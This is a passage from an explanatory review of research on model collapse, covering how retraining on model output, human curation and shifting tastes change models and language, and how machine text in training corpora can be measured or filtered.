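Without real data, perplexity improved for two rounds, by which time entropy had already dropped by a quarter. With 10% real data, the final perplexity was slightly better than at the start, but entropy was more than a third lower. If Zhang used natural logarithms, this drop is equivalent to going from about 32 equally likely tokens to about nine. Lower entropy is not always harmful, since a model that has learned more can be more certain, but perplexity alone would not have revealed the change.

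In this experiment, the model without real data deteriorated far more than OPT-125m did in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. They started every round from a pretrained model and prompted it with human text, which may have limited the damage. The difference is another reason not to take any single figure as the general rate of collapse.

Zhang also tested how easily models recover, this time on TinyStories. After brief training with 0.5% real data, the round-two model's perplexity fell to 64, but the round-eight model's fell only to 124. Longer training with 10% real data brought both to about 40. The damage was reversible, but later models needed more human text and training to recover. These figures come from a single run.

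Zhang proposes an automatic system that monitors entropy and reduces a model's exposure to synthetic data when entropy falls. The system prevented visible collapse in all five runs. Holding exposure constant at the system's average level also prevented it, and gave slightly better perplexity (10.9 against 11.9). Zhang points out that a developer would not know the right level in advance. In this test, however, using less synthetic text seems to have mattered more than the timing of the reductions.

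### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Some disagreements about model collapse are about what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, many of them unstated. Each definition fits at least one of the results described so far.

| What counts as collapse | A result that fits |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in loss | GPT-2's perplexity of 208 after ten rounds without real data |
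| Any rise in loss | Regression with all data kept, where the error rises by up to 64% |
| Loss that grows without limit | Regression with replacement |
| Variance that shrinks to zero | The bell curve that a developer refits to its own samples |
| A change in scaling laws | The error that remains in *Strong Model Collapse* |
| Distinct kinds of content that vanish or blur together | Image models that end up producing one type of face |
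| Loss of rare content | Items that are missing from a finite sample |
| New content foreign to the original data | Text that the first OPT-125m model would never have produced |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In a 2023 study by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a model that generated faces doubled by the fifth round of retraining and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider the same result evidence that keeping earlier data avoids collapse, because the error stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

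The disappearance of rare content matters most to whether models keep learning the human generator, and average loss measures it poorly. If a model halves the probability of everything in the rarest 1% of human text and spreads the difference proportionally over the rest, its average loss rises by only about 0.002. The small GPT-2 model in the TinyStories experiment had a loss of 1.82, so a change this small would be almost invisible.

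Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language results therefore show that keeping earlier data prevents a large rise in average loss, but not that the models retained rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the choice between replacing and keeping data to any definition of collapse that does not rely on average loss. They expect models to lose some rare content in practice, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. These losses would disproportionately affect minority groups, whose language and concerns make up a small part of the corpus.

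### How closely the experiments resemble pretraining

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that studies should reflect how developers pretrain leading models. Computing power, dataset size and data quality are all increasing, and synthetic text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it, though the human share falls. They therefore reject predictions of a catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study that introduced the comparison between replacing and keeping data, so the assessment is not independent. But its central objection is sound, because training a model does not erase existing web text, and developers already have large collections of text from before ChatGPT.

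The experiments supporting the reassuring view are also far from real pretraining. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' largest language model had 126 million parameters, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 32,000 times as many as TinyStories contains. When all data was kept, they report language results only up to about round five, so the claim that the error stays bounded over many rounds depends on the regression.

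A further problem is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the experiment are already machine text. The stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, and contain little of the rare content that a model trained on the web could lose. The language experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* use a similar collection, written by another language model.

Developers may not be able to train on all the text they keep. If it grows faster than their computing budget, they have to train on a sample, and machine text may gradually take up more of that sample. Schaeffer and colleagues report that loss appears to stabilise in such experiments, but that no theory had yet explained why. Other assumptions in the experiments are too pessimistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no human text after the first round, and most of these studies put the models' output straight into the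 next corpus without anyone choosing what to post.

The experiments also usually follow one model and its successors, while text on the web comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output and finds that collapse depends on where a model's data ultimately come from. A model that learns only from stable sources does not collapse, even when all of its training text is synthetic. Collapse does occur in a wide range of scenarios when a model receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A company that trains on web text can therefore pick up errors from another company's models even if it protects its own human data.

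A more realistic test would retrain large models on accumulated web text for several rounds and measure how much rare content each one retains.

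## When people's choices and tastes follow the model

Experiments on model collapse usually leave out curation. People choose which of a model's outputs to post, so the text that reaches the web reflects their preferences as well as the model's probabilities.

### How small preferences add up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, treat this curation as a reweighting of the model's output. The model produces K candidates, and a person picks one. The chance of picking candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like it. If K is large and the next model trains only on the chosen candidates, then

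Pₜ₊₁(x) = Pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the output of Pₜ).

Because the denominator is the same for every text, each round multiplies the odds of one phrasing over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards. Suppose a model uses phrasing A 55% of the time and phrasing B 45%, and A's reward is 0.2 higher. This is a weak preference, since a person shown one of each picks A only 55% of the time.

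| Retraining round | Odds of A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 20 | 67 | 98.5% |

B almost disappears, although it began as nearly half of the output. Unlike sampling error, which removes rare items at random, curation can remove common ones, even in large samples. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model eventually produces only the items with the highest reward, as long as it gave them some probability at the start. This takes longer when people choose among fewer candidates. With only two, a person often sees the same phrasing twice and has no choice to make, so A reaches about 90% after twenty rounds.

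This is the same formula as for preference training in the first section, so twenty rounds of curation have the same effect as one round of preference training with k = 20. A developer who trains on posted model text is therefore also training on users' preferences, without collecting any ratings.

Juzek and Ward's raters showed a 52.4% preference for models' favourite words. If even this small preference decided what people posted, and rewards never changed, a wording's share would rise from 50% to 87% in twenty rounds. But if readers tire of a phrase as it spreads, its reward falls and its share stops growing.

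### Human text limits the drift

The calculation so far leaves out human text. With a machine share λ, the update becomes

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)H + λ × (the curated output of Pₜ).

In Hardt's equation, which has no curation, any constant share of fresh human text brings the model back to H. With curation, even a model that starts at H moves away from it, because people select from its output. If people writing alone use A 55% of the time, the example settles at the following values.

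| Machine share λ | Eventual share of A |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 56.5% |
| 0.50 | 59.7% |
| 0.90 | 81% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

At a machine share of 24%, the weak preference adds only 1.5 percentage points. Even if people picked A over B 73% of the time, A would settle at about 61%. Curation can therefore change a mostly human corpus only slightly, provided that the human text itself does not change.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the human distribution, but it applies only when the machine share λ is below 1/K, which is 25% for a service that offers four candidates.

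One test of the theory used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. An image classifier stood in for the people. When the classifier favoured airplanes, the model was generating almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the classifier favoured any image it could identify with confidence, whatever the class. Some classes still became more common than others, because the classifier recognised them more easily. When generated images made up only a third of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal.

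Ferbach and colleagues have real evidence of selection among generated images. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four versions for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only those that users chose to enlarge. The people who choose may also be unrepresentative. According to the documentation of another image dataset, its curators were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

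Some users may maliciously pick images to mislead the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates such users. In the simulations, adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage they caused.

### Selection by the software

Software can also favour some outputs before any person sees them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of health workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the human labels are "nurse". A program that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A program that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, makes more mistakes on individual photographs but keeps the share at 67%.

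Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if a chosen statistic of the model's output, such as the share of nurses, always stays within δ of its value in the training data. They assume that developers keep all earlier data, and that each round adds human and machine examples in constant proportions. If more data never makes the method less faithful, the model's average deviation from the human value cannot exceed

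δ / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.24 the limit is 1.3δ, and with λ = 0.8 it is 5δ. A small initial error therefore stays small unless machine text dominates the additions.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 repeatedly to complete sentences from the web, adding 4,000 machine and 1,000 human examples each round. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Human completions contained an average of 0.1 quotation marks. When the model sampled from its more likely words, its average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues also used, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

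People would not regret every difference that gets amplified. Under beam search, toxic language fell from 14.5% to 11.5% of completions, because the first model was already less toxic than the human text (23%). Under sampling, it stayed at 14.5%.

These results explain why faithful sampling makes the loop more stable, but chatbots do not sample faithfully from human text. Preference training changes their probabilities, and users then choose among the answers. Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that they assumed a fixed human distribution and left out users' choice of what to post.

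### When badly served users leave

People can also influence the next corpus when they stop using a model. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, study a loop in which a group that the model serves badly sends fewer requests. The next model then trains on fewer examples from that group and may serve it even worse.

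The study compared two ways of training. In the retraining loop, every round starts again from the same base model. In the incremental loop, each round continues from the previous model, so the model's earlier tendencies carry over along with the text it generated.

In their news task, models continued left-leaning and right-leaning American articles, and a classifier judged the political leaning of each continuation. The researchers treated left-leaning articles as the disadvantaged group and reduced their share every round. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a balanced test set.

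| | Incremental loop | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| After three rounds on real articles | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| After three rounds on model text | 71.4% | 64.9% |

The changing mix of articles raised the share by 4 to 5 points even when all the articles were real. Model text added another 12 points in the incremental loop and 4 in the retraining loop. The continuations also became less coherent.

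A second task measured whether models preferred factual answers to creative ones, with creative writing as the shrinking group. This preference also grew in both loops. Keeping earlier data held the preference close to the level reached with real data, but in the news task it only slowed the rise.

The third task used easy and hard mathematics problems, with hard ones as the disadvantaged group. The gap in accuracy between the groups narrowed, but overall accuracy fell too, so the fall in "disparate bias" that Wang and colleagues report is hardly an improvement. For example, if accuracy drops from 80% to 50% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, the gap halves even though the model does worse on both.

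To reduce bias, Wang and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt and scored them for fluency and for similarity to the original human continuation. They kept high-scoring responses and took more of them from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this reduced bias more than any other method they tried. On the creative-writing task, only keeping earlier data reduced it more. But the similarity score requires the human continuation, and a developer who has that text could train on it directly.

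These experiments used real models but simulated users. The researchers set the disadvantaged group to shrink on a fixed schedule, regardless of how good the answers were. Wang and colleagues explain that they could not obtain data on user preferences from working products. Their results show what happens to a model if badly served people leave, but the experiments did not test whether people do leave.

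### Preferences that move towards the model

In the work covered so far, people's preferences stay the same while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets both change. It describes each item by a list of features, such as how formal or humorous a text is, and people's preferences by a list w of how much they like each feature. An item's reward is high when its features match w. Each round has two updates.

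First, the developer trains on a mixture of reference data and curated model output:

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) × reference data + λ × (the output of Pₜ, curated according to wₜ).

Then people's preferences move part of the way towards what the new model produces:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − κ)wₜ + κ × (the average features of Pₜ₊₁'s output).

The adaptation rate κ lies between 0 and 1. The reference data correspond to H and do not change, so in this model people's tastes affect which model-generated text they keep but not what they write.

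In the example with two phrasings, let w contain two numbers, how much people like A and how much they like B, and let each be that phrasing's reward. People start out indifferent. With κ = 0.1, many candidates and no reference data, the share of A changes as follows.

| Round | Model starts with 55% A | Model starts with 45% A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
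| 20 | 97% | 3% |

The model's small initial lean, which could be an accident of training, determines what people come to prefer. They then select more text that leans the same way, and the next model, trained on that text, leans further.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every item has an end state in which the model produces only that item and people's preferences match it. Their proof that an item will take over covers only starting points close to its end state, although their introduction suggests that any slightly preferred item will eventually do so. If the items have no features in common, the proof requires one of them to already make up at least 87.5% of the output. The example shows that an item can also take over starting from a much smaller share, which the proof does not cover.

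With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any start. In the example, suppose the reference text contains A and B equally often. If λ is below two-thirds, the model always ends at 50% A. At λ = 0.9, it ends at about 91% or 9% A, depending on where it began. The general proof guarantees a single end state in this example only if λ is below 0.3%. Even with the weakest preferences, the proof doesn't cover values of λ above one-sixth.

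Wei and colleagues tested these predictions using classifiers to simulate users. They retrained an image model only on its own curated output. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images in each round, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares in both runs.

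A repeat of the experiment used GPT-2 and news texts on four subjects: world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Without real news, an initial preference for sport raised sport's share above 90% by round ten, and an initial preference for science and technology did the same for that subject. Real news again limited the shift. But the text results were less regular, and GPT-2 did not produce the four subjects equally often even when it trained only on a balanced set of real articles.

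These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, because the researchers set κ to 0.01. After ten rounds, over 90% of the weight was still on the users' original preference, so fixed preferences would have produced almost the same result. When they raised κ to 0.3 in the image experiment, airplanes came to dominate more slowly. The model initially generated all ten classes, which weakened the users' preference for airplanes before the loop strengthened it again. A model can therefore broaden tastes for a time if its output is more varied than what people would choose.

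The rule for w also assumes that people always move towards what they see, but the podcast speakers who began to avoid "delve" moved away from it.

### From tastes to beliefs

Adopting a model's phrasing doesn't change a person's opinions, but similar feedback could. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as a state in which an idea becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. They propose that chatbots could cause it by learning beliefs from their users and repeating them back to those users, who mistake them for independent confirmation.

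In one mathematical model, a group of users and a single language model try to estimate an unknown number. Each of them makes a new, imprecise measurement in every round. The language model combines its own measurements with the users' current beliefs, and each user combines their measurements with the language model's reported belief. Users mistakenly count this report as new evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views.

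Suppose a model has n users. It gives weight u to each user's belief, and each user gives weight v to the model's belief. Evidence that one user reports reaches the model with weight u and returns to each of the n users with weight v, so each trip around the loop multiplies its total weight by n × u × v. If this product is above one, the weight of early evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a constant amount per round, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. If the product is one or less, the group finds the right value. With 100 users, the product exceeds one when u and v are both above 0.1.

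Here, "wrong" means only that the group's final estimate will not be exactly right. The theorem does not establish how large the error will be. The estimate is a weighted average of many people's early measurements, so it can be fairly accurate if their errors are independent. The more serious problem is that later evidence can no longer correct it. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from outside the loop can counteract lock-in.

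They then simulated the process in words. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano each received an opinion on a contested question from Reddit, such as whether population decline benefits future generations. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as an authority. The opinions started spread out, but over 200 rounds they gathered near one extreme on all four questions. However, the same language model played every part, and its instructions specified how far to trust the authority. The agreement could come from the model's own tendencies, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

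### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with GPT models on a public website over about a year. After removing what looked like automated use, they extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

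Overall, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant.

The researchers then examined the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date suggests that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Some other measures gave weaker or opposite results.

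A further analysis of the most active 1% of users compared each person's messages before and after the switches. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. Even if the new versions caused the drops, the data only record what people typed into a chatbot, and someone can stop asking about religion without changing their mind about it. The analysis also assumes that each new version had learned from conversations like these, which outsiders cannot check.

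Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on opinions covers only half of the feedback loop, because no later model was trained on what the participants wrote. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers people see. Such experiments could measure how much a model changes people's beliefs. Researchers would still have to find out how much of that change reaches the next model's training text.

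## Telling human text from model text in a training corpus

To measure how much of a model's influence reaches the next corpus, a developer has to separate text that models wrote from text that people wrote differently because of models. Word counts alone cannot separate the two, however large the corpus.

Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in text from before ChatGPT and 22 times per million in a new corpus, and that models use it 100 times per million. If people write as they did before, the machine share λ must satisfy

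10 × (1 − λ) + 100 × λ = 22,

which gives λ = 12/90, or 13.3%. But if people now use the word 22 times per million themselves, the corpus may contain no machine text at all. Any λ up to 22% fits the count, provided that people use the word (22 − 100λ)/(1 − λ) times per million.

| Machine share λ | People's uses per million | Change in people's use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | More than doubled |
| 5% | 17.9 | Up 79% |
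| 10% | 13.3 | Up 33% |
| 13.3% | 10 | None |
| 20% | 2.5 | Down 75% |

Even a fall in people's use is possible, as with "crucial", which models overuse but podcast speakers came to say less often.

Counting more words does not determine the machine share λ, because each word adds its own unknown human rate. If people have moved a fraction b of the way from their old distribution H towards the models' distribution P, then a fraction (1 − λ)(1 − b) of the corpus follows H and the rest follows P. All combinations of λ and b that make this product 0.867 predict the same frequency for every word, including a machine share of 13.3% with unchanged writers and a machine share of 10% with b = 0.037.

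The distribution of words over pages gives more information. If models wrote 13.3% of the pages, the words that models overuse would occur together on those pages, whereas a general change in how people write would spread the words over all pages. A single word is weak evidence, because even at 100 uses per million it appears on only about one in ten pages of 1,000 words. Detectors therefore combine many features. But some people pick up a model's style more than others, so the words can also cluster on pages that people wrote. An analyst needs outside information about who wrote what to tell the explanations apart.

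### Text from before ChatGPT

The safest evidence that a text is human-written is its age. A page archived before 30 November 2022 cannot contain text from ChatGPT, and *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, uses this date as the cutoff for its human texts. Visokay and colleagues use an earlier cutoff, the end of 2021, because the GPT-3.5 models came into use in 2022. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written some web text before then, but Visokay and colleagues consider the amount negligible.

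A date on a web page is weaker evidence of human authorship than a capture date. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models recognise machine text. They excluded some supposedly pre-2022 web snippets from their trusted human texts because the snippets had AI-written summaries attached.

Dates can also mislead a detector. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 changed at most four, no more than it did when given the same prompt twice.

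Old text also becomes less useful as a reference every year. An archive can show that people used the word 10 times per million in 2021, but the calculation needs their present rate. If that rate would have risen to 14 even without models, the machine share would be 8/86, or 9.3%, instead of 13.3%. For words that entered the language after 2022, the archive has no rate.

### The end of wordfreq

The Wordfreq project estimated how often people used words in more than 40 languages. Its sources included Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, according to 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*. In 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that she would not update it beyond its 2021 data. She wrote in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans."

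According to Slashdot's summary of her note, Speer had found the spam that was always on the web manageable, but fluent model text was harder to deal with. For example, she said ChatGPT had raised the overall frequency of "delve" by an order of magnitude. That is plausible for scientific abstracts, but the rise in podcast speech was far smaller, so the size of the distortion depends on the kind of text.

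Speer had other reasons for ending wordfreq besides pollution. X no longer offered its raw data, Reddit had begun to charge a high price for its archives, and she did not want her work to benefit generative AI. The end of wordfreq shows that a project built on mixed web text could no longer treat its counts as counts of human language, but given her other reasons, it does not prove that nobody can measure human word use after 2021. The last version remains available, as Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* reports, and it gives later studies the reference with a known date that they need.

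### Detectors and people who write like models

Researchers usually test detectors on older human writing because they can be confident that a human wrote it. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), for example, takes its news articles from the long-established CNN/Daily Mail collection. The resulting error rates may understate how often detectors misclassify text by people whose style has since become more like that of the models.

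Suppose that models wrote 10% of a corpus and that a detector catches 90% of their text. It wrongly flags 1% of old human writing, but 5% of what people write now. If all the human text in the corpus is recent, the detector flags 13.5% of the corpus. A researcher who corrects this figure with the old error rate will estimate a machine share of about 14%, which is four points too high because the detector now mistakes more human text for model text.

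Visokay and colleagues let their detectors' error rates shift once after the control period. The data alone cannot separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of machine text, so they rely on a prior assumption about the size of the shift to tell the two apart.

So far, the best detectors seem to rarely mistake human text for model text. On 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues trusted to be human, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully machine-written texts.

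Detectors are harder to test on recent writing, because nobody can verify its authorship in the same way. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as machine text 0.5% of 812 news articles that Pangram had classed as human, all published after the models in the study were released. Some of the flagged articles may be machine text that Pangram missed. The comparison also leaves out any human article that Pangram mistook for machine text, and that kind of error matters most here. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer.

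In a more direct test of influence from the same study, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram classed 96% of a sample of these stories as human prose, and Claude Opus 5.5 classed all of them as human. Borrowing a model's ideas therefore rarely made these writers' prose look machine-made, so a filter based on prose would leave the model's ideas in the corpus.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had supplied the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right answer for 98% of these stories and Gemini 4 Argon for only 30%. A reliable test of this kind would find ideas that a model supplied for a particular text, but it would be much harder to recognise an opinion that someone picked up from a chatbot a year earlier and now holds as their own.

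Text written with a model's help is also still hard to classify. Fable 5.2 recognised machine prose in 81% of texts that a model had polished, rewritten or written from a person's ideas. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Whether a filter should remove such a text depends as much on how model text is defined as on how accurately the filter detects it.

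### Watermarks and records of authorship

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's software adds while it generates text. In one common design, the software uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two random-looking halves, and slightly favours one half when it picks the next word. A program that has the rule can count the favoured words in a text. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about seven, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

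Watermarking avoids the problem detectors have with people who write like models. Someone who picks up "delve" from a chatbot does not pick up the watermark, because the half of the vocabulary it favours changes from word to word. If every model marked its output and the marks survived, a developer could measure λ directly and then calculate how often people use a word. In the example, a λ of 10% would mean that people use the word 13.3 times per million.

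The absence of a watermark does little to show that a human wrote a text. Users of openly available models can switch watermarking off, heavy editing weakens a watermark, and nobody can add one to machine text already spread across the web. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) treats watermarking as a complement to detection, and assumes that someone assembling a web corpus has no labels for individual documents and no logs from the models.

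A provenance record, which documents how a text was written, can be much more precise. Visokay and colleagues used AITDNA, a collection of 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited writers. The writers produced 258 of them together with a model, and the collection records how much of each text came from the model. The median share was 77%.

Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on these co-written texts. One flagged 94% of them and the other 34%, so the amount of assisted text a filter removes depends largely on the choice of detector. A complete record of the writing session would show who produced each word, but not how much the model's text influenced the words the person added. It would also miss any help the writer received outside the session.

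### Speech and supervised writing

Anderson and colleagues turned to unscripted podcasts because, for many texts, linguists can no longer assume that a person wrote them, a problem the team calls "human-authorship indeterminacy."

But word rates in speech are a poor substitute for word rates in prose. Fourteen words on the list, including "underscore" and "commendable", never occurred in the podcasts, so the recordings give no usable human rate for them. A linguist who used the rates for speech would overestimate the machine share of a written corpus.

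Researchers can instead supervise people while they write. The AITDNA collection includes 95 texts that people wrote without a model, but this sample is too small to measure how often rare words occur. If the texts averaged 500 words, they would total 47,500 words. A word with a rate of 10 per million would appear about 0.5 times on average, and a word with a rate of 22 per million would appear about once. Researchers would need something like a million words, or 2,000 such texts, to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

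The participants would also have to resemble the people who write the web, and the tasks would have to resemble what they write there. If those conditions held and the participants used the word 18 times per million, the machine share would be 4/82, or about 5%. This would settle who wrote the corpus but not why people's use had risen from 10 to 18, because participants who write alone may still have read model text for years.

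### Scoring a whole corpus

Myakala and colleagues try to avoid judging individual texts. Their system, SynthSentry, which they presented in September 2026, scores an entire corpus or a batch of documents before training. It needs no examples of machine text and uses three statistics:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words relative to the total number of words. Machine text may draw on a narrower vocabulary.
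- N-gram tail truncation measures how quickly frequencies fall from common word sequences to rare ones. A steep fall suggests that rare sequences are missing.
- Cross-model perplexity variance measures how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is. Earlier work on detectors suggests that they disagree less about machine text.

The system compares these statistics, f, with their averages μ in reference text from before the spread of generative models:

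score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

With only one statistic, the score would be the number of standard deviations from the reference average. If lexical diversity averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a corpus at 0.54 would score 3. The matrix Σ describes how the three statistics vary together in clean text, so the score doesn't count the same deviation twice.

The first results are weak evidence for the method. Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny corpora from eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates. The combined score's ranking of the corpora had a correlation of 0.930 with their share of template text, but lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.969. They explain that a measure of vocabulary easily detects repetitive templates. The score's other two statistics are meant to detect fluent machine text, which this test did not contain.

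A second test used text from four small language models. For each model, the researchers scored 12 clean and 12 machine-written documents. A randomly chosen machine-written document scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 82% to 96% of the time, even when the scoring panel included no model related to the one that wrote the machine text. The results varied too much between repetitions to show whether detection is harder without a related model on the panel.

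The system had a false alarm rate of 21% on clean batches of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, against a target of 5%, when the researchers set its threshold on the same 15 documents that supplied the reference averages. The rate fell to 4.4% when they used a separate set of 100 documents for the threshold. Most of this "human" text came from templates, however, so real legal or clinical writing may produce different errors.

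The researchers also tested whether removing the highest-scoring batches helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% contamination and trained a small model on what remained after each round of removal. The model already recalled all or nearly all the facts before any removal, so there was little or no room for improvement. Removing 75% of the batches also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell to 75% in one run and 63% in the other.

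SynthSentry has the same basic limitation as the detectors. Its reference text comes from the past, so it would flag a corpus whose human writers had narrowed their vocabulary under the influence of models. Myakala and colleagues did not test it against existing detectors or on text from repeated retraining. For now, it is a proposal for screening corpora, and it does not recover the human distribution.

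### What developers filter

A developer can remove some machine text without identifying it perfectly. But recent work on pretraining data is mostly about quality or subject matter, and developers seem to have published little about filtering by whether a person or a model wrote the text.

In *TBDFiltering* (2026), a language model scores web documents for quality. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens selected this way did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. Like other quality filters, this one may let fluent machine text through, a weakness Myakala and colleagues also point out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests removing text about AI, whether people or models wrote it. The gains were too small to justify the complexity and the risk of losing useful data.

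*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering matters less as developers use more computing power. It also predicts that Common Crawl will contain more machine text in future. But its web data date from before 2023 and probably contain little machine text, so its experiments do not show that developers can ignore it on today's web.

Some developers add machine text on purpose. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to compare web text with model-rephrased text, model-generated textbooks, and mixtures of these. Developers who generate such data know which documents are synthetic and can choose how much of them to include, but they don't know which documents already in the web data are machine-written.

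### What remains after filtering

Filtering by origin could remove most of the text that people copy from a model and post unedited. Suppose 24% of the text a developer collects comes from models. A detector that catches 97% of it and almost never flags human writing would reduce λ from 24% to about 0.9%. If the detector caught only 81%, as Fable 5.2 did with the texts that included polished writing, λ would fall to about 6%.

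Cost is an obstacle to checking a whole training corpus. Desai and colleagues give standard prices of $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram 4.1. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. If these pages were as long as the documents in the study, checking one snapshot would cost about $43 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and $600 million with Pangram 4.1. Developers could run smaller detectors on their own hardware for much less, probably with more errors.

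Even a perfect filter would not recover the old human distribution. Suppose that models wrote 10% of the corpus and people now use the example word 13.3 times per million, up from 10. Removing all the machine text lowers the word's frequency from 22 to 13.3. The filter cannot remove the rest of the increase because it comes from human authors.

A stricter filter could bring the word's frequency back to 10 per million by removing human text as well. If nine-tenths of the human text still used the word 10 times per million and the rest used it 43 times, discarding that last tenth would restore the old frequency, but it would also discard everything else in those texts. Myakala and colleagues warn that filters may wrongly remove writing by non-native speakers and texts in plain language, which training corpora already lack. And if some of the rise came from an ordinary change in fashion, the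 filter would erase a change that models had not caused.

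## Whether there is still a fixed human generator to learn

If earlier models changed how people write, even a perfectly filtered corpus does not come from the fixed distribution H in the mixture equation. Whether a fixed human generator still exists depends on which of four claims someone means by it.

### Four claims about human text

At minimum, a fixed archive of past human text exists. Nobody can change how people wrote in 2015, and developers have copies of web pages from before ChatGPT. They can estimate the word frequencies in these copies as precisely as the amount of text allows. But the archive is a sample of what people published in one period, so it contains nothing about later events.

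A stronger claim is that people today write in a stable way, so that unaided text from this year and next year follows the same distribution. Researchers could test this by having similar groups of people do similar writing tasks under supervision every year and comparing their word use. The podcast studies suggest that speakers' use of most common words has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, while their use of a few rare words has shifted noticeably. Yearly samples would reveal such changes but not explain them.

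Attributing changes in human writing to language models assumes that people would have written in some definite way if companies had never deployed the models. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this the counterfactual baseline, and they define machine-attributable change as the difference between it and actual language use. Nobody can observe the baseline after the models' release, so researchers estimate it from earlier trends or from words and groups that models affected less. These estimates get weaker each year, because researchers must project the trends further beyond the data and the comparison groups read more text by people who use models.

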